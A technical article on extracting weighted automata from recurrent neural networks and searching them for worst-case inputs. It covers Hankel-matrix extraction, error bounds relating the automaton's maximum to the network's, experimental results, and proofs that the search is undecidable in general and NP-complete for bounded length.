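# Worst-case search over weighted automata extracted from recurrent neural networks

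## Weighted automata, recurrent networks and what a reliable worst-case search would mean

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read as a vector of numbers. Engineers train such networks to score sequences, such as how likely an email is to be spam or how suspicious a stream of operating-system calls looks. A weighted automaton is an older and simpler device, a finite-state machine that assigns a number to every sequence. Researchers have developed ways to build weighted automata that imitate trained recurrent networks, a process called extraction. The extracted automaton is usually much smaller than the network and easier to analyse.

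One possible analysis is a worst-case search, which looks for the sequence with the highest score or the sequence on which the network deviates most from what it should compute. The search runs on the automaton, but the user wants an answer about the network.

### Words, weights and paths

The alphabet is a fixed, finite set of symbols. A word is a finite sequence of these symbols, and its length is the number of symbols in it. Requiring a finite alphabet still allows practical uses. Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, point to such networks that predict intrusions, detect malware and predict where proteins bind to DNA.

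A weighted automaton has finitely many states, a start vector α and a final vector β with one entry per state, and a square matrix M(x) for each symbol x. The entry of M(x) in row p and column q is the weight of the transition from state p to state q on x, and a zero means that there is no such transition. A path reads a word by taking one transition per symbol. To get the weight of a word, multiply the transition weights along each path that reads it, together with the start weight of the path's first state and the final weight of its last, and add up the results. For a word w = x₁x₂…xₙ this is

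A(w) = Σ α(q₀) · M(x₁)(q₀,q₁) ⋯ M(xₙ)(qₙ₋₁,qₙ) · β(qₙ),

where the sum runs over all sequences of states q₀, …, qₙ. Matrix multiplication performs exactly this sum, so the same number is

A(w) = α · M(x₁) · M(x₂) ⋯ M(xₙ) · β,

with α as a row and β as a column. The second form is the one to compute with. An automaton with ten states can have up to 10²¹ paths for a word of length 20, but multiplying a vector by twenty ten-by-ten matrices takes about two thousand multiplications. The vector partway through has a plain meaning too: each entry is the total weight of all paths that end in that state, as *Rational Transductors* (2026) describes it.

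The weights can be any real numbers, including negative ones, as in a three-state example from Okudono and colleagues. Negative weights let paths cancel each other, and even without them, many low-weight paths can add up to more than one high-weight path. The path with the highest weight is therefore a poor guide to the word with the highest weight.

Here is an automaton small enough to check by hand. It has two states and the alphabet {a, b}, with

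- start vector (1/2, 1/2) and final vector (1, 1);
- M(a) = diag(0.9, 0.1), the matrix with 0.9 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere;
- M(b) = diag(0.1, 0.9).

One can picture two biased coins. The first shows a nine times in ten, the second shows b nine times in ten. Somebody picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly, and the weight of a word is the probability that the tosses spell it. For aa this is ½(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.41, and for bb it is the same. For ab it is ½(0.9·0.1 + 0.1·0.9) = 0.09, and again the same for ba. Among words of length exactly 2, then, the highest weight is 0.41, and two words share it. (Fixing the length matters here, since a single a already weighs 0.5.)

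Every word in this automaton follows two paths, one per coin. In a deterministic automaton, each word follows at most one path. *Computing the linear hull* (Bell and Smertnig, 2022) gives the exact condition, which is at most one start state and, from each state, at most one transition per symbol. The search for the heaviest word is tractable for deterministic automata because it becomes a search for the best path through a graph. Ordinary automata, which only accept or reject, always have a deterministic equivalent, but some weighted automata, including the two-coin automaton, do not.

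To see why, suppose a deterministic automaton gave every word the same weight as the two-state one. It has finitely many states, so two of the prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on must lead to the same state. Any continuation then follows the same path from both, so the two resulting weights always differ by the same factor. For a and aa, however, the factor depends on the continuation. Adding another a gives 0.41 and 0.365, a factor of about 0.89, while adding b gives 0.09 and 0.045, a factor of 0.5. The same mismatch arises for any two of these prefixes, because after n copies of a the two entries of the state vector are in the ratio 9ⁿ to 1, which differs for every n. Each ratio puts the vector on a different line through the origin. Under Bell and Smertnig's general test, a deterministic equivalent exists only if finitely many such lines contain every vector that the smallest equivalent automaton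 can reach.

### The network as a machine with infinitely many states

Okudono and colleagues treat a recurrent network almost as a black box with three parts: a start state h₀, which is a vector of d real numbers; a transition function g, which maps a vector and a symbol to the next vector; and an output function o, which maps a vector to a real number. On the word w = x₁x₂…xₙ, the network computes hᵢ = g(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) for each symbol in turn and outputs R(w) = o(hₙ). Bollig (2026) suggests in *Verification of Neural Networks* that the network can be viewed as an automaton with infinitely many states, one for each possible vector.

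A weighted automaton fits the same description. Its start state is α, its transition function multiplies the current vector by M(x), and its output function multiplies by β. A trained network's functions are typically nonlinear, which lets networks compute some things that no weighted automaton can, so an extracted automaton is generally only an approximation. The extraction error on a word w is the gap between R(w) and A(w).

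### Who wants the worst word

A test set measures how a network performs on typical inputs. It provides little information about rare ones, and for some purposes a single bad input is what matters.

One such purpose is checking a network against a specification, a precise statement of what it should compute. Gutiérrez, Okudono and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic Algorithm for the Weight Maximization Problem on Weighted Automata*, trained a network on 9,000 strings of digits and parentheses, of length up to 20. The target was 1 − 2^(−depth) if the parentheses balance and nest at most two deep, and 0 otherwise. For example, (1)(2) should score 1/2, ((1))(2) should score 3/4 and (((1))) should score 0. Depth is capped so that a weighted automaton B can compute the target exactly, because the method only works for specifications of that kind.

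They then extracted a six-state automaton A from the network and combined it with the eight-state specification B by placing the two side by side and negating B's start vector. The resulting automaton gives each word w the weight A(w) − B(w). Its heaviest word is the one on which A overshoots the specification most, and swapping A and B finds the largest undershoot. The largest departure their search found was about 0.0141, and the string 777999() was among those with the largest departures. A designer who needed a tighter tolerance would have reason to return to training the network.

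The other use is to check whether a score can cross a threshold. Suppose a network scores sequences of system calls for signs of intrusion and has already read a certain prefix. We want to know whether any continuation can push the score past the alarm level. In the automaton, this is again a search for the heaviest word, but it starts from the vector reached after the prefix. In the coin example, the prefix a leaves the vector (0.45, 0.05). With one more symbol to come and an alarm level of 0.4, another a would raise the alarm with a score of 0.41, while b would give only 0.09.

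Testing every word on the network would take too long. With the twelve symbols of the parentheses task, there are about 4 × 10²¹ words of length up to 20, and testing them at a billion words a second would take more than a hundred thousand years. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) want to extend the approach to the transformers behind large language models, but have not yet implemented it on real ones. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, they note that a method which only feeds in words and reads off outputs may, in the worst case, have to try essentially all words before it can guarantee a result for all of them. This holds however cleverly the method chooses its queries, because any untried word could be the bad one. An automaton gives a search more information to use, because its matrices can be inspected directly.

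### Undecidable, NP-complete, sound

That openness does not make the search easy. With no limit on length, there may be no heaviest word. For example, if the only transition doubles the weight, longer words are always heavier. Even when the weights stay between 0 and 1, whether any word reaches a given threshold is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in finite time for every automaton. Bollig proves the same for a simple class of recurrent networks by showing that they can simulate probabilistic automata, a subclass of weighted automata. Replacing the network with an automaton therefore does not remove the undecidability.

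Gutiérrez and colleagues consider only words of length 1 to k, on the ground that people checking a system have little interest in extremely long examples. There are finitely many words of these lengths, so a heaviest one exists and an algorithm can find it by trying them all. Any resulting guarantee covers only words up to length k. Finding the heaviest word is called bounded weight maximisation, and deciding whether some word of length at most k has at least a given weight is NP-complete.

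Answers to NP-complete problems are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, which takes effort to solve but only seconds to check. To check a candidate word here, one multiplies some matrices and compares the result with the threshold. There are tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, and a fast method for one would yield fast methods for all (Lance Fortnow, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Whether such a method exists is the open P versus NP problem, and most computer scientists expect that none does. Still, these problems are not known to need exponential time. Fortnow's earlier post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) refers to an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis,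 a well-known conjecture that, roughly, they do need it, although he does not expect the algorithm to beat existing solvers in practice.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so many automata may still be easy to search. But it explains why many searches return a good word without proving it is the best, and why others return only an upper bound. A method is sound if it is never wrong when it reports that no word exceeds a given value, but a sound bound can still be too loose to help. In the coin example, no transition weighs more than 0.9 and the start weights add up to 1, so no word of length 2 can weigh more than 0.81. This bound is sound but nearly twice the true maximum of 0.41.

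### From the automaton's maximum to the network's

Suppose now that somebody has found the automaton's maximum. What follows for the network? Take the words of length at most k, and suppose that R and A differ by at most e on every one of them. Let u be a word on which the network's output is highest, and v a word on which the automaton's weight is highest. Then

R(u) ≤ A(u) + e ≤ A(v) + e.

The first step uses the error bound, and the second holds because v is the automaton's best word. In the other direction, R(u) ≥ R(v) ≥ A(v) − e. Together these give

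|max R − max A| ≤ e.

The proof works for any two functions on the same finite set of words. The only difficulty is showing that the error bound e holds on every word. An average error over sampled words does not by itself establish this, so it cannot simply replace e.

The inequality also applies to specifications. If A is within e of R, then |A − B| is within e of |R − B|, so the largest departures of the automaton and the network from the specification also differ by at most e. If the 0.0141 from the parentheses task were the automaton's exact maximum and e were 0.02, the network might meet its specification perfectly or miss it by as much as 0.034.

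In practice the search may also fall short of the automaton's maximum. Let w be the word it returns, and let s be the search error, the amount by which A(w) falls below max A. Then

A(w) − e ≤ max R ≤ A(w) + s + e.

A longer or smarter search can reduce the search error s but not the extraction error e. A better automaton can reduce e, but it still has to be searched. The network's output on the returned word w can fall short of the network's true maximum by as much as s + 2e, because the automaton may overestimate the output on w and underestimate the output on the true worst-case word, by up to e each.

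The coin example shows this with s = 0. Let e be 0.05, and suppose the search reports aa, with weight 0.41. The network might output 0.36 on aa and 0.46 on bb, which would put the reported word 0.10 below the worst one. The worst word is still either aa or bb, since the network can output at most 0.14 on ab and ba. If e is 0.2, the worst word could be ab, because the network could output 0.21 on aa and bb and 0.29 on ab.

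### Three things "reliable" can mean

Calling a worst-case search reliable might mean that **each reported failure is real**. This is the easiest property to secure, because it can be checked without knowing s or e, by running the network on the reported word and seeing whether the output is as bad as the search suggested. With an alarm level of 0.4 and the numbers just given, the check would expose aa as a false alarm, since the network outputs only 0.36 on it. It would not find bb, which does set off the alarm. A search that reports only real failures can still miss others, so an empty report doesn't show that the network has no failures.

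Or they might mean that **the automaton's maximum is certified**. An exact search makes s zero, and a sound upper bound puts a proven limit on it. This is a mathematical guarantee, but only about the automaton. In the coin example, the word aa is a certified maximum of the automaton but still a false alarm on the network.

A safety case usually needs a **certified maximum for the network**, meaning a proof that no word of length at most k drives the network's output above a stated value. If a sound method shows that the automaton's output never exceeds U on these words, then the network's output never exceeds U + e, provided that someone has proved that the two outputs differ by at most e on every such word. This upper limit strictly requires only one side of the error bound, that the network's output never exceeds the automaton's by more than e. But that side must hold even on words nobody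 has tried, whereas a single run of the network is enough to show that its maximum is at least some value.

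## How a weighted automaton is extracted from a recurrent network

Gutiérrez and colleagues extracted the automaton A with a procedure that Okudono and colleagues had developed for networks with real-valued output. The procedure runs the network on chosen words, arranges the outputs in a table and computes an automaton from the table. It then looks for a word on which the automaton and the network disagree, adds that word to the table and repeats the process. This yields an automaton but no proven bound e on its error.

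### The Hankel table

The table is a piece of a Hankel matrix. Its rows stand for prefixes and its columns for suffixes, and the entry in row p and column s is the value of the word ps. The full matrix is infinite, but small pieces are easy to write down. For the two-coin automaton, with ε standing for the empty word, one piece is:

| | ε | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ε** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
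| **b** | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The row for b equals the row for ε minus the row for a, so two rows are enough to produce all three, and the table has rank 2. Longer prefixes don't raise the rank. The row for ab is 0.09 times the row for ε, because one a and one b leave the two coins equally likely again. The row for aa is the row for a minus 0.09 times the row for ε.

A classical theorem explains why the rank matters. A weighted automaton can compute a function exactly when the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank, and the rank is then the number of states in the smallest such automaton. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, build their own extraction method on this theorem, because its proof is also a recipe. Take a finite piece H of the matrix that has the same rank r as the whole and contains every prefix of its row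 labels. Factor it as H = PS, where P has r columns and S has r rows. For each symbol x, let Hₓ be the table whose entry for p and s is the value of pxs. Then the automaton is

α = h·S⁺, M(x) = P⁺·Hₓ·S⁺, β = P⁺·h′,

where h is the row of H for the empty prefix and h′ is the column for the empty suffix. The sign ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which does the job of an inverse for matrices that have none.

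### Why the weights come out signed

H can be factored in many ways. The usual choice is the singular value decomposition, which splits a table into layers, each of them one column multiplied by one row, and gives each layer a size, its singular value. The coin table has two layers. The larger one, with singular value 1.5, is the table of a single fair coin, with 1 for the empty word, 0.5 for one symbol and 0.25 for two. The smaller one, with singular value 0.32, adds 0.16 for aa and bb and subtracts 0.16 for ab and ba. If P and S share each singular value evenly, the recipe gives

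- start vector (1, 0) and final vector (1, 0);
- M(a) with rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5);
- M(b) with rows (0.5, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.5).

This automaton gives every word the same weight as the original, but its states no longer represent coins. The first state behaves like a fair coin, and the second carries a correction. The word ab now has one path that stays in the first state, with weight 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, and another that passes through the second, with weight 0.4 · (−0.4) = −0.16. These weights add up to 0.09.

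The extracted automaton has negative weights even though the original had none, and this normally happens. If all entries of the table are positive, the column of the largest layer has entries of one sign only. The decomposition makes every other column perpendicular to it, so those columns must contain both positive and negative entries. The extraction also does not push transition weights towards zero, so most states generally have a transition to most others, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the word.

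The automata that Okudono and colleagues published have this form. They extracted a three-state automaton from a network whose target values lie between 0 and 1, and even its correct value of 0 for the empty word is the sum of 0.223 and −0.223. The signs and the many paths come from the linear algebra of the table. The regression in the paper's title only guides the search for words on which the network and the automaton disagree.

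### The learning loop

The loop is based on L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987 for learning ordinary automata, which Balle and Mohri later extended to weighted automata. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on one word and writes the output into the table. An equivalence query checks whether the current automaton matches the network and, if not, returns a counterexample, a word on which the two differ.

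Between equivalence queries, the algorithm fills the table until it is closed. A table is closed when, for every row label u and every symbol x, the row for ux is a linear combination of rows already in the table. In the coin example, the table might begin with only the row for ε. The row for a is not a multiple of that row, so a becomes a row label too. The rows for b, aa and ab are linear combinations of the rows for ε and a, so the table is closed and yields a two-state automaton.

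If the target were itself a weighted automaton, its outputs were exact and equivalence queries were always answered correctly, each counterexample would raise the rank of the table. The rank cannot exceed the number of states in the smallest automaton for the target, so the loop would eventually end with an exact copy.

A trained network offers no way to answer an equivalence query exactly. Okudono and colleagues replace the answer with a search for a counterexample. It keeps a queue of candidate words, which at first holds only the empty word, and repeats these steps:

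1. Take the word h with the highest priority from the queue.
2. Run the network and the automaton on h. If their outputs differ by 0.05 or more, return h as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise check a map p from the network's hidden vectors to the automaton's state vectors, and refit it by regression if it has become inconsistent with the words examined so far.
4. Use p to place h among the earlier words. If more than M of them lie close by, do not extend h.
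5. If the region is less crowded, add every one-symbol extension of h to the queue. The farther h lies from its nearest earlier word, the higher their priority.

If the queue runs empty, the search returns "equivalent" and the extraction ends. The map is based on the idea that the network should behave similarly after any two words that leave it in similar states, so one word can stand for the other. The search therefore focuses on words that lead to states unlike those already reached. The method needs access to the network's hidden vectors and outputs, but not its internal weights.

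### Where approximation enters

Approximation begins in the table. The outputs of a trained network almost never satisfy a linear relation exactly, so each new row would count as independent and add a state. The procedure avoids this by treating singular values below a threshold, the **rank tolerance**, as zero. In the coin example, a tolerance of 0.5 would discard the layer with singular value 0.32, leaving a one-state automaton in which every symbol halves the weight. This automaton gives all four two-symbol words a weight of 0.25, so searching it could not reveal that aa and bb are the heaviest.

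Okudono and colleagues start with a large tolerance and shrink it whenever an equivalence query returns the same counterexample twice in a row, which means the automaton did not account for that counterexample. Starting with a small tolerance can make the automaton fit short words too closely and produce huge errors on long ones.

A gap counts as a disagreement if it reaches the **error tolerance** of 0.05. Checking every word up to length k and finding no such gap would prove 0.05 as a value for e. The search checks only some of the words, so 0.05 is a stopping rule and not a bound. It is also coarse for some uses. Gutiérrez and colleagues found a departure of only 0.0141 in the parentheses task, and an automaton extracted at this setting could hide a departure of that size or create one.

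The rule about crowded regions is more serious for a worst-case search. The search reaches a word only by extending its prefixes one symbol at a time, so if it does not extend a prefix h, it never examines any word that begins with h. With twelve symbols and a length limit of 20, failing to extend one three-symbol prefix excludes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ words.

The rule would do no harm if close neighbours really did behave alike. Two state vectors x and y of an n-state automaton count as neighbours when

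Σ βᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² < 0.05²/n.

This guarantees that the automaton's outputs at x and y differ by less than 0.05 if the word ends there, but not that they stay close after further symbols, because a state with final weight zero contributes nothing to the sum. In the signed coin automaton, the final vector is (1, 0), and the state vectors after a and after b are (0.5, 0.4) and (0.5, −0.4). The formula treats these two vectors as identical, but after one more a the outputs are 0.41 and 0.09.

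Real extractions have such states too. In the three-state automaton above, one final weight is zero, and in a six-state automaton from the same network, three final weights are zero up to rounding. A larger M makes the search less likely to abandon a region too early, but also makes it slower.

The **length cut-off** is 20 symbols, the length of the longest training words. When the word at the head of the queue is longer than that, the search stops and reports equivalence, even if shorter words are still waiting. The reasoning is that if the most promising candidate is over the limit, the words within it are unlikely to be counterexamples. This is a sensible heuristic for saving time, but it leaves the automaton's behaviour beyond length 20 untested.

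Whatever the settings, extraction is also limited because networks can compute functions that no weighted automaton can. Okudono and colleagues tried their method on one such function, the parentheses task without the cap on depth. No automaton can compute it because its Hankel matrix has infinite rank. When the prefix is n opening parentheses and the suffix is m closing ones, with n and m from 1 upwards, the entries are non-zero all along the diagonal, where n equals m, and zero everywhere else.

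For words of bounded length, an automaton with enough states could still match the function exactly, since there are only finitely many values to reproduce. Strings of up to 20 symbols can nest ten deep, but with M = 5 the procedure found the three-state automaton, which recognises balanced strings only to depth one. With M = 15 it found the six-state automaton, which recognises them only to depth two.

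The six-state automaton also has a subtler fault. Digits don't affect the score, so their matrices should leave the state vector unchanged, as the identity matrix does. All ten are close to the identity, but each has a diagonal entry between 1.01 and 1.02 instead of 1. Over eighteen digits, the corresponding component of the vector grows by roughly a quarter.

Finally, the search may never end. If the words it examines keep landing in uncrowded regions and none is a counterexample, the queue never empties. In practice, a time limit then stops the search.

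### Measured accuracy and cost

To test the method, Okudono and colleagues generated random weighted automata with 4 to 15 symbols and 10 to 20 states, scaled so that their outputs lie between 0 and 1. They trained a network on each automaton, using 9,000 words of length up to 20. Each network was a two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory) of dimension 50. LSTMs are a common type of recurrent network with gates that control what information the network keeps or discards. This is a favourable test because the networks had learned functions that an automaton can compute.

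For comparison, they replaced the regression-guided search with a breadth-first one, which goes through all words in order of length and stops a fixed number of words after the last counterexample. The averages below are over eight settings with five random automata each, with training words drawn uniformly.

| Search for counterexamples | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
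| Regression-guided, M = 2 | 5.45 | 6,625 |
| Regression-guided, M = 5 | 4.40 | 6,394 |
| Breadth-first, 500 words | 15.9 | 1,778 |
| Breadth-first, 1,000 words | 8.92 | 3,107 |
| Breadth-first, 2,000 words | 6.04 | 4,110 |
| Breadth-first, 3,000 words | 5.25 | 5,078 |
| Breadth-first, 5,000 words | 4.21 | 6,549 |

A mean squared error of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02, though the error on a single word can be much larger. The regression helped little here, since the breadth-first search was slightly more accurate and took about as long.

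The breadth-first search also has the advantage of a narrow guarantee, which the averages do not reflect. When it ends by itself, it has compared the final automaton with the network on every word in its range and found a gap of at most 0.05. The first 5,000 words include every word up to length 5 with four symbols, but only up to length 3 with fifteen. The range extends further only if the search has already found a counterexample further down the list. The regression-guided search looks at longer words but guarantees nothing, even for the short words it skips.

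In a second experiment, each symbol in a training word could occur only in one unbroken block, so aabccc was allowed but aaba was not. The regression-guided search with M = 2 was the most accurate method overall, with errors of about 5 to 8 × 10⁻⁴ in most settings. Okudono and colleagues suggest that a small M keeps the search away from patterns absent from the training data, where the network behaves erratically. They also measured accuracy only on words of the permitted kind. This is a drawback for a worst-case search, because the erratic region is a likely place to find the worst word.

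Running time rose steeply with the size of the alphabet. With M = 5 and ten-state originals, extraction took an average of 338 seconds for four symbols and 5,311 seconds for ten. For fifteen symbols the average was 10,000 seconds, which was the time limit, so all five runs must have hit it, and the automata they returned had not passed even the heuristic equivalence check.

The extracted automata generally had a few times as many states as the originals. When the original had fifteen symbols and twenty states, the extracted automaton averaged 38.2 states. The extracted automata still ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, taking 0.023 milliseconds per word against 30, even though only the networks used a graphics processor. This speed helps a search that has to evaluate millions of words.

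### Other ways to extract an automaton

For a worst-case search, the most important properties of an extraction method are whether its automaton outputs a number or only a yes or no, and whether that automaton is deterministic. Ayache and colleagues produce the same kind of automaton as Okudono's procedure, with signed weights and many paths per word, but without equivalence queries. They sample a few hundred prefixes and suffixes, fill the table by running the network, and keep a chosen number of singular values. The method doesn't use the network's internal states, so it works on any black box that assigns a number to each word.

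Ayache and colleagues tested the extraction on networks trained on 48 synthetic problems and two real datasets. The automata predicted the data almost as well as the networks on all but two of the synthetic problems, and on several problems about 25 states were enough. The automata often gave words negative weights, although the networks output probabilities, which cannot be negative. On one real dataset, of fuel consumption in trucks, the share of test words with a negative weight rose above 40% as the number of states grew. Ayache and colleagues found that the network gave these words extremely low probabilities, so they treated negative weights as a probability of zero. The negative weights hardly affect a search for the highest weight, but a search for the lowest weight would return artefacts.

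Transition weights that come from counting are never negative. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran a network on its training data and grouped the hidden vectors into clusters, which became the states. The weight of a transition is the share of observed steps that went from one cluster to the other on the given symbol. A cluster can lead to several others on the same symbol, so the automaton is not deterministic. But no path can cancel another, so the weight of any single path is a lower bound on the weight of the word.

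The method also works with large alphabets. For a network that flags toxic comments, with an alphabet of 24,806 words, the extracted automaton chose the same label as the network on 86% of test inputs. That may be good enough for explaining a classifier.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the simplest way to extract a deterministic automaton, which is the easiest kind to search. Every hidden vector that the network reaches becomes a state, and words that lead to the same vector share a state because the network processes whatever follows them in the same way. In most trained networks, different words rarely lead to exactly the same vector, so practical methods merge vectors that are close.

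Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this inside the L* loop, with a classifier that divides the hidden space into regions. Okudono and colleagues adapted this method, replacing the regions with the regression map. Weiss and colleagues' automata only accept or reject, so they have no score to maximise. In 2019 the same three researchers published a version for language models that extracts deterministic automata with probabilities. Zhang and colleagues compared this version with their own clustering method on ten benchmark datasets. The deterministic automata agreed with the network's top prediction 59% of the time on average, against 75% for the clustered ones, and took about eight times as long to extract.

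Newer work has mostly widened the range of inputs, not made the weights more accurate. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts accept-or-reject automata whose transitions carry intervals, so the inputs can be real numbers instead of symbols from a finite alphabet. On seven small benchmark languages and real-valued versions of them, the automata matched the networks completely in tests, with at most four states. The evidence for the match is experimental because the method can produce an automaton that accepts words the network rejects.

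*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) describes a tool that extracts deterministic automata with a small memory for data values. The tool can certify that small changes to an input leave the automaton's output unchanged. The report notes that this certificate covers only the automaton, and the network's output may still change for one of those inputs. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) reports that studies have found it far more difficult to extract accurate automata from gated networks such as LSTMs, and that attempts with transformers have had mixed success.

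One recent method would produce smaller weighted automata, but nobody appears to have applied it to neural networks yet. *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (Ferreira, Batz and Silva, 2026) replaces the Hankel table with equations that an automaton with n states must satisfy to give the right weight to every word seen so far. The equations are passed to an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints or shows that there are none. If there is no solution, the method tries n + 1 states. When it ends, the automaton has the fewest states possible, provided the equivalence queries were answered correctly.

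Ferreira and colleagues tested their learning method on automata they had built themselves, with up to eight states. The weights were truth values or whole numbers, combined by operations such as minimum and addition. They expect that solvers could also handle real weights, but leave this to future work. Noise would probably be an obstacle too, because the equations require exact agreement and a network's outputs would require more states with almost every new word.

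None of the extractions of real-valued automata described so far has a proven bound on the error over all words up to a given length. Two papers from 2026 do state error bounds. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* follows a model forward from its start and prunes unlikely continuations. The transformer paper by Agarwal and colleagues gives a bound that covers every word up to a cut-off length, but the computation required grows exponentially with that length.

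## Why finding the highest-weight word is undecidable in general and NP-complete for bounded length

Even if the extracted automaton computes exactly what the network computes, finding its highest-weight word is undecidable in general and NP-complete when word length is bounded. The same is true of searching the network directly.

### No limit on length

A weighted automaton may have no highest-weight word, either because the weights grow without bound or because they approach a limit without reaching it. For an example of the second case, suppose an automaton has one symbol, a, and two states, and starts with weight 1 in the first state. Each a moves half of the first state's weight to the second, where it stays. If only the second state has a final weight, equal to 1, the word made of n copies of a has weight 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. These weights (0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on) approach 1, but each word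 weighs less than the next, so none has the highest weight.

No general method can tell these situations apart. Blondel and Canterini (2003) proved in *Undecidable problems for probabilistic automata of fixed dimension* that it is undecidable whether all products formed from two given 47-by-47 matrices with nonnegative rational entries stay below a common bound. It is also undecidable whether a probabilistic automaton accepts words with probability arbitrarily close to 1, although *A Class of Probabilistic Automata with a Decidable Value 1 Problem* gives an algorithm for leaktight automata, a restricted class.

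Some other kinds of weight are easier to handle. In a tropical automaton, a path's weight is the sum of its transition weights, and a word's weight is that of its lightest path. *Representing One Letter Weighted Automata Over the Tropical Semiring* (2026) shows that boundedness is decidable but coNP-complete for tropical automata with a single symbol, so evidence of unbounded growth is quick to check but may be hard to find.

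One could give up on the heaviest word and settle for a yes-or-no question: does any word weigh at least λ? This is undecidable too, even for **probabilistic automata**. In these, the start weights are probabilities that add up to 1, and so are the weights of the transitions that leave each state on each symbol. Accepting states have final weight 1 and all others 0. The weight of a word is the probability of ending in an accepting state after reading it. (The two-coin automaton is of a different kind, because there the weights of all words of one length add up to 1. In a probabilistic automaton, every word could have weight 1.)

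Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved undecidability in 1969. Most later papers credit Azaria Paz, whose 1971 book reproduces Nasu and Honda's proof and acknowledges them. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) traces this history and presents three proofs.

### A card puzzle inside an automaton

One of these proofs starts from Post's Correspondence Problem, which can be pictured as a card puzzle. Each card has one string of binary digits on top and another on the bottom, and there are unlimited copies of every card. The task is to decide whether some row of cards spells the same string on the top and the bottom. Suppose card A has 0 over 01 and card B has 11 over 1. The row AB is a solution because both sides spell 011, but BA is not, since it spells 110 over 101. No algorithm can decide this for every set of cards, even if each set has only five cards.

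To turn the puzzle into an automaton, we treat each card as a symbol, so a word is a row of cards. We read the string on top as a binary fraction, so 011 stands for 0.011 in binary, or 3/8. A three-state automaton can accept with exactly this probability. It starts in an undecided state. When it reads a card whose top string has ℓ digits and value v as a binary fraction, it accepts permanently with probability v, stays undecided with probability 2^(−ℓ), and otherwise rejects permanently. On AB, it cannot accept at A, stays undecided with probability 1/2, and then accepts at B with probability 3/4, so its acceptance probability is 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8. A similar automaton for the bottom strings accepts AB with probability 1/4 + 1/4 · 1/2, which is also 3/8.

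Let φ and ψ be the two acceptance probabilities. If the row solves the puzzle, then φ = ψ. A row that doesn't solve it can also give φ = ψ when its two strings differ only in trailing zeros, because 0.01 and 0.010 are the same number. Inserting a 1 after every digit on every card prevents this, so φ = ψ exactly when the row solves the puzzle.

What remains is to turn an equation into a threshold. Rote describes a trick that Gimbert and Oualhadj used in *Probabilistic Automata On Finite Words* (2010). Toss a fair coin to choose between the top automaton and the bottom automaton with its verdict reversed. The combination accepts with probability x = ½φ + ½(1 − ψ), which equals ½ exactly when φ = ψ. Now run this combination alongside an independent copy with its verdict reversed, and accept only if both accept. The probability is

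x(1 − x) = ¼ − ¼(φ − ψ)².

The row AB therefore weighs 1/4, and BA weighs 63/256, or about 0.246. Some non-empty word weighs at least 1/4 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm for the threshold question would also determine whether the puzzle has one.

### What undecidability rules out

If some word exceeds the threshold, trying all words in order of length will eventually find it. But there can be no general rule for when to stop. If a formula gave, for every automaton and threshold, a length by which a heavy word must have appeared if one exists, then trying all words up to that length would decide the threshold question. So somebody who has certified an automaton up to length 20 cannot, in general, compute a larger k for which checking all words up to length k would certify the automaton for words of every length.

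The small size of extracted automata doesn't make the problem decidable. Blondel and Canterini's undecidability proof for two symbols needs 46 states. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) reduced this to 18 states for two symbols and seven for four symbols. The threshold question is undecidable even for one particular seven-state automaton with fixed matrices, where only the start vector varies. The alarm question from the intrusion example has this form, because the automaton is fixed and the prefix already read determines the start vector, although a prefix can produce only some of the possible vectors. All of these results carry over to weighted automata in general.

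The problem remains undecidable even if a rough answer is enough. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton published a different proof in 1989, based on a simple computer with two counters that can run any program. Whether such a machine ever halts is undecidable. The words in their proof are transcripts of the machine's run, repeated many times. A finite automaton cannot track counters of unlimited size, so it checks them by tossing coins, and almost always reaches no verdict. When it does reach one, "correct" and "incorrect" are equally likely for a correct transcript, but a single mistake makes "incorrect" at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct". The automaton accepts at the first "correct" and rejects at the tenth "incorrect".

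So if the machine halts, some word has a weight above 0.99, and if it never halts, every word has a weight of at most 0.01. No algorithm can tell these two cases apart for every machine, so none can estimate the supremum of the weights to within even 0.4 for every automaton. The same construction works with thresholds arbitrarily close to 1 and 0.

The words involved are very long, however. Rote estimates that a run of m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) repetitions, which is already 5.6 × 10¹⁵ for five steps. The undecidability result therefore matters little for a network that reads sequences of twenty symbols.

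One way to avoid undecidability is to restrict the automata. *Probabilistic Automata of Bounded Ambiguity* (2022) notes that almost all natural decision problems about probabilistic automata are undecidable, which is why researchers study subclasses with limits on structure, dimension or randomness. Extraction gives no control over such properties, so it is more practical to restrict the words searched.

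### At most k symbols

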